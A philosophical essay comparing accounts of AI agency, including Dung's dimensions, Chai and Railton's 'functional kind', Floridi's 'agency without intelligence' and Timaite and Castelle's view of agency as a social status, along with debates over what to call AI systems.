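Under Dung's rule for comparing systems, Claude ranks above ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the car ranks above AlphaGo. The rule gives no ranking between Claude and the car, ChatGPT and the car, or ChatGPT and AlphaGo.

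Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT 2 for efficacy, whereas by Dung's criteria it gets zero. Both scores rest on the same fact, that the program produces text and people take any further action. Suppose it tells a man to stop taking his blood pressure tablets, and he does. Dung can say that the man did this himself. A regulator will care more that the chatbot's answer changed what he did, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count this kind of influence. Neither choice is a mistake, but a score has meaning only within the scheme that produced it.

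Generality is more useful for regulating AI systems than for measuring their agency. A honeybee does only a few things, yet it is a much clearer case of an agent than ChatGPT-3.5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that some of the definitions they surveyed don't mention generality. Regulators still have good reason to want a generality score, because a system that can do many kinds of work can also cause harm in places where nobody tested it.

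They suggest that periodic review may be enough for a system at autonomy level 1, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They also stress that changing a system's tools or setting can change its profile. If a company lets the calendar assistant delete meetings rather than only suggest deletions, the assistant's efficacy rises even though the underlying model is the same. In medicine, according to *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026), the systems developers envisage vary widely in how far they work without supervision, and some may still serve as supportive tools, like conventional decision-support software.

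### Lists and explanations

Dimensions of agency can explain behaviour only if there is some reason why they belong together. Recording people's height, postcode and shoe size would place them in a multidimensional space, but it would explain nothing. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) divides AI agency into computational, social and legal dimensions. This division may well help criminologists decide what to investigate, but a parliament could change a system's legal position without changing anything the system can do.

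A single dimension of agency can help explain how an agent behaves. Dung mentions experiments on outcome devaluation, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenters then make the food unpleasant, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it should press less at its next chance, even before the lever produces any more food. If it was pressing from habit, it should carry on for a while. So a high score for goal-directedness predicts how the animal will behave in a situation it hasn't met. A profile that makes several predictions like this is more than a list of features, though the features might still be unrelated.

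In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton group seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. Their reason is that the capacities form a "functional kind", meaning that they work together and allow a system to do things such as pursue a goal over time in changing circumstances.

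One of their examples is a household robot that keeps a kitchen stocked. Suppose it sees half a carton of milk, wants to prevent shortages, and expects the milk to last until Friday, so it decides not to order any. The milk runs out on Wednesday. The robot can now revise its estimate of how much milk the family drinks, but only because it had an expectation that turned out to be wrong. It needed a representation of the fridge to form that expectation, and without a goal it would have had no reason to prefer ordering to not ordering. Removing one of these capacities would therefore damage several others.

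Systems with only a few of the capacities have low profiles. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds somewhere on a reef to settle. Chai and Railton are willing to call it an agent as long as we remember its limits. A motion-sensitive light switch has even fewer of the capacities, and a grain of sand in a current has none, even if its path looks like the larva's.

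Autonomy doesn't fit this explanation as well as the other six capacities. Chai and Railton define it as exercising those capacities more or less without outside control. If the family has to approve every order, the robot's expectations, plans and learning can all work as before. Autonomy in this sense therefore at least partly describes how people use the system, rather than another component it needs.

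The capacities also seem to occur together less consistently in machines than in animals. Dung remarks that his first three dimensions are of little use for comparing animals, because every living thing has at least a little of each, but help in comparing AI systems, because many lack one or more. Animals had to be able to find food without help to survive, whereas engineers could build a chatbot with vast knowledge that could do nothing until someone typed a question.

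### The unifying claim

Some people draw a more ambitious conclusion from the connections between these capacities. They think intelligence, rationality, autonomy and responsibility are best understood through agency, because any explanation of what each one is, or how a system comes to have it, must start with a system that acts. If they are right, many separate debates in the philosophy of AI are about different aspects of one subject.

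Russell and Norvig's textbook already treats AI this way. Wong quotes their statement that their "main unifying theme is the idea of an intelligent agent". He notes that AI researchers are much more cautious about saying their systems understand anything than about calling them agents, and suggests that the fame of Searle's argument against machine understanding may be the reason. A textbook can be organised around the idea of an agent even if the systems it describes aren't agents. PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, the abstract of a talk, observes that Stuart Russell and the philosopher Luciano Floridi both define AI in terms of agency, and recommends a definition that leaves open whether AI systems have it. That seems wise, since otherwise the definition would settle whether AI systems are agents before anyone had examined them.

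The claim that agency unifies the philosophy of AI is most convincing about responsibility, because people blame one another for what they do or fail to do but don't blame objects such as rocks. It also works well for rational choice, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory begins with someone who has options. Rational belief is harder to include. A program that correctly updates the probability of rain from barometer readings is reasoning well by the laws of probability, even if it never chooses anything.

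Autonomy presupposes agency only in some senses of the word. Something that governs its own actions must be able to act, but a weather station runs independently whether or not it is an agent. Enactivists understand autonomy as self-maintenance and use it to explain agency, rather than the reverse. Most of the dispute is about whether intelligence presupposes agency.

### Learning by acting

Chai and Railton argue that intelligence grows out of agency. An agent acts on an expectation, and the result can contradict it, so every action also tests that expectation. The earliest agents in nature had to solve the problems of survival and reproduction. Their descendants solved a wider range of problems in more kinds of environment, and intelligence developed along with the ability to act.

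Their main artificial example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. Another example is a well-known 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in an apparatus where one kitten walked around and its movements carried the other in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight in the normal way.

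This is good evidence that a system can learn things by acting that it doesn't learn by watching, but weaker evidence that intelligence always develops this way. AlphaZero's developers gave it the rules of its games, and it could play millions of them. Few problems outside games have such clear rules and allow so many attempts. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text, before anyone gave them tools or let them try things out. Chai and Railton themselves say that people don't usually regard AlphaFold as an agent, because it only predicts the structures of proteins. Yet working out a protein's structure used to take skilled biologists a great deal of time, so AlphaFold has some intelligence if solving hard problems is a mark of it.

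Chai and Railton could reply that AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had found by experiment, and that language models learned from people who had spent their lives acting and seeing the results, so the intelligence did come from agency, though not the program's own. This is probably true, but it supports only part of the unifying claim. Weightlifting makes people strong, but they remain strong when they aren't lifting, and someone could be strong without ever having lifted a weight. Similarly, intelligence could generally come from acting without consisting in it, and an intelligent system need not be an agent.

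### Agency without intelligence, or the reverse

The philosophers Floridi and Barandiaran both conclude that current AI separates agency from intelligence, but in opposite directions. Floridi (2023) states his view in his title, *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, explains his view that AI systems act effectively, solve problems and have serious consequences without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Barandiaran instead describes current AI as intelligence without agency.

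Much of this disagreement is about words. When Floridi talks about agency, he means roughly what he and Sanders meant in 2004, which requires no mind and no goals. He uses "intelligence" for something that does require a mind. Barandiaran requires self-maintenance for agency but is more relaxed about intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros say that language models produce results very similar to those that require high levels of intelligence in humans. Combining the definitions in every possible way gives four different verdicts on the same chatbot or assistant:

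| | Intelligence as successful performance | Intelligence as genuine understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Agency as effective action | Both | Agency only |
| Agency as self-maintenance | Intelligence only | Neither |

The right-hand column depends on Floridi being correct that the systems understand nothing, which is partly a question of fact. Experiments in which researchers altered a network's internal picture of an Othello board, or suppressed the word "rabbit" while a model was writing a couplet, are evidence about whether anything like reasoning goes on inside. If further experiments found a great deal of it, Floridi would have to change his mind or require something more for understanding. The bottom row depends on whether AI systems produce and sustain themselves. Hardly anyone thinks that today's do, so the two philosophers have less to disagree about there.

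Some definitions are still better than others. Barandiaran and Almendros object that people often assume language models are agents, citing Floridi as an example. They argue that minds developed in nature through the evolution of agency, so calling a language model an agent implies that it is on the way to having a mind. They are right to warn that readers may infer this, but Floridi's point is that the implication doesn't hold for machines. He prefers to ask what kind of agency AI is, because he thinks the answer matters for design, governance and regulation.

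Another objection to Floridi is that some of the agency he attributes to AI may belong to a person and a program working together. If a lawyer has a chatbot draft a letter, then checks and sends it, the lawyer supplies plenty of intelligence. The objection works well for the chatbots of 2023, but less well for an assistant that sends an email while its user is asleep.

Of the two slogans, only "intelligence without agency" threatens the unifying claim, because it contradicts the idea that only agents can be intelligent. "Agency without intelligence" is compatible with that idea, which doesn't require every agent to be intelligent, and a bacterium presumably isn't. But Barandiaran and Almendros' point about evolution supports Chai and Railton's account of how intelligence first appeared. So someone could accept that agency explains the origin of intelligence in animals and deny that it explains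 what intelligence is in a machine. Wong also points out that if acting requires reasons, as Davidson holds, and having reasons requires some intelligence or understanding, then agency depends on intelligence, and Floridi's agency without intelligence is impossible.

### Different questions, different kinds of agency

Pluralists think the search for a single concept of agency is a mistake. Sebo distinguished minimal, intentional and rational agency to help people ask about the capacities that matter for a particular moral question. According to Facal, Dominic Martin, who teaches ethics at the Université du Québec à Montréal, similarly recommended starting with the practical problem, such as responsibility or governance, before asking what AI systems truly are.

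Dung's dimensions show why this is attractive. Suppose a company wants to delete an old assistant, and someone asks whether this would wrong the assistant. Planning might matter, because one bad thing about death is that it frustrates long-term goals. Reflection might matter more, because a being that considers its goals and endorses them has some claim to care about them. Dung commits to neither view, and many philosophers think that only the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences counts. Someone might also ask whether the same assistant could do serious damage before anyone noticed. Dung thinks autonomy, efficacy and planning are all relevant to this second question, but that the effect of reflection is unclear, because it might make the system less predictable or less inclined to seek power. A single score for agency would be a poor answer to both questions.

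A defender of unity can reply that goal-directedness matters to both, because a system with no goals has no interests of the kind that agency could provide and no reason to accumulate power. Wong mentions that psychologists and neuroscientists have a well-developed science of agency, which suggests that the word refers to something real and not just a loose collection of capacities. But that science mostly concerns humans and other animals, in which the capacities occur together anyway. And the goal-directedness that all these cases share is so minimal that a thermostat has it. A shared requirement isn't enough to unify them, just as a theory of breathing wouldn't unify football, surgery and chess.

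### Agency as a status

In *Agents without Agency*, a 2025 conference paper, Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle reject both the unified property and the profile. They argue that agency is a status people give one another, not something an individual has in any quantity, and that it depends on who can hold whom to account. They compared six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. Five located agency entirely in the individual and left out accountability. The sixth, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included part of it, an expectation that an agent will return a favour.

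They suggest some questions for people who use AI agents. Would you blame the agent for a failure, and would blaming it make any difference? Would you give it a present and expect one in return? If these questions sound silly, they argue, the system isn't an agent in the sense that matters between people. They compare this status to a licence, and point out that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate.

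Unlike a profile, this account can explain why two cars with identical software may differ in standing if one of them is in a state that has withdrawn its permission. That difference matters a great deal after an accident. The account also points to a danger that Timaite and Castelle call "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability by blaming their AI agents for what happened. In a similar case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

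However, it has serious problems as a complete theory of agency. A woman alone on an island has nobody to hold her to account, but she still acts when she builds a raft. Timaite and Castelle could say that she learned to answer for herself among other people, but that would not explain how a spider can act. Changing the calendar assistant's status also would not affect whether it tries again after a failed deletion, because that depends on how it works.

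Timaite and Castelle also compare researchers who look for hidden intentions in language models to the Azande witch-doctors of Central Africa, who used oracles to find out who had caused a misfortune. The comparison suggests that the researchers are looking for something that isn't there. But on Timaite and Castelle's own theory, the models are agents for the researchers who treat them as agents, so it is hard to see what those researchers have got wrong. Their best answer is probably that agency requires people or the law to hold the system to account consistently, so a few people's attributions aren't enough. Barandiaran and Almendros are unlikely to accept this either, since they deny that social convention can settle what a system is.

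### What to call them

Even if agency is a matter of degree, the word "agent" may mislead people who are unfamiliar with the idea of an agency profile. Facal reports that Anandi Hattiangadi raised this worry at the symposium. She denies that language models have intentions, and thinks people treating them as autonomous agents is a more immediate danger than the models becoming autonomous agents. For example, a man who believes that his AI assistant wants his mother to be well may let it manage her medicines and stop checking its work.

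Alexis Morin-Martel, a philosopher at the same symposium, described a harm in the other direction. People expect one another, but not things, to explain themselves and apologise. As it becomes harder to tell whether a message came from a person, they may begin to suspect everyone they deal with online, and treat real people as objects to manage or ignore. This could happen whether or not any AI system is an agent.

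Audrey Durand, a computer scientist at Université Laval, noted that researchers have long talked about "training" models without implying that machines learn as people do. She thinks words such as "wanting" and "deciding" are riskier now that the systems behave so much more like people. Avoiding these words has risks too. A woman who has heard that her assistant is "just autocomplete" may give it access to her bank account because she assumes it can't spend money. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they also criticise people who dismiss the models as mere statistics and so overlook what they can do.

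Both vocabularies are still in use. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 papers by professional philosophers on the ethics of AI agents and had to allow for both the engineering and the philosophical meaning of the word. One paper they quote distinguishes technical autonomy from decisional autonomy, since a system may run entirely by itself and still only give advice.

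Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety at HEC Montréal, recommended that researchers say how they define and measure such terms. A company could do the same for its customers, telling Omar, for example, that Pip keeps notes between conversations, starts work at seven each morning, and can spend up to £50 without asking him. Omar would then know what he needed to check, and Hattiangadi could accept the description because it doesn't imply that Pip wants anything.
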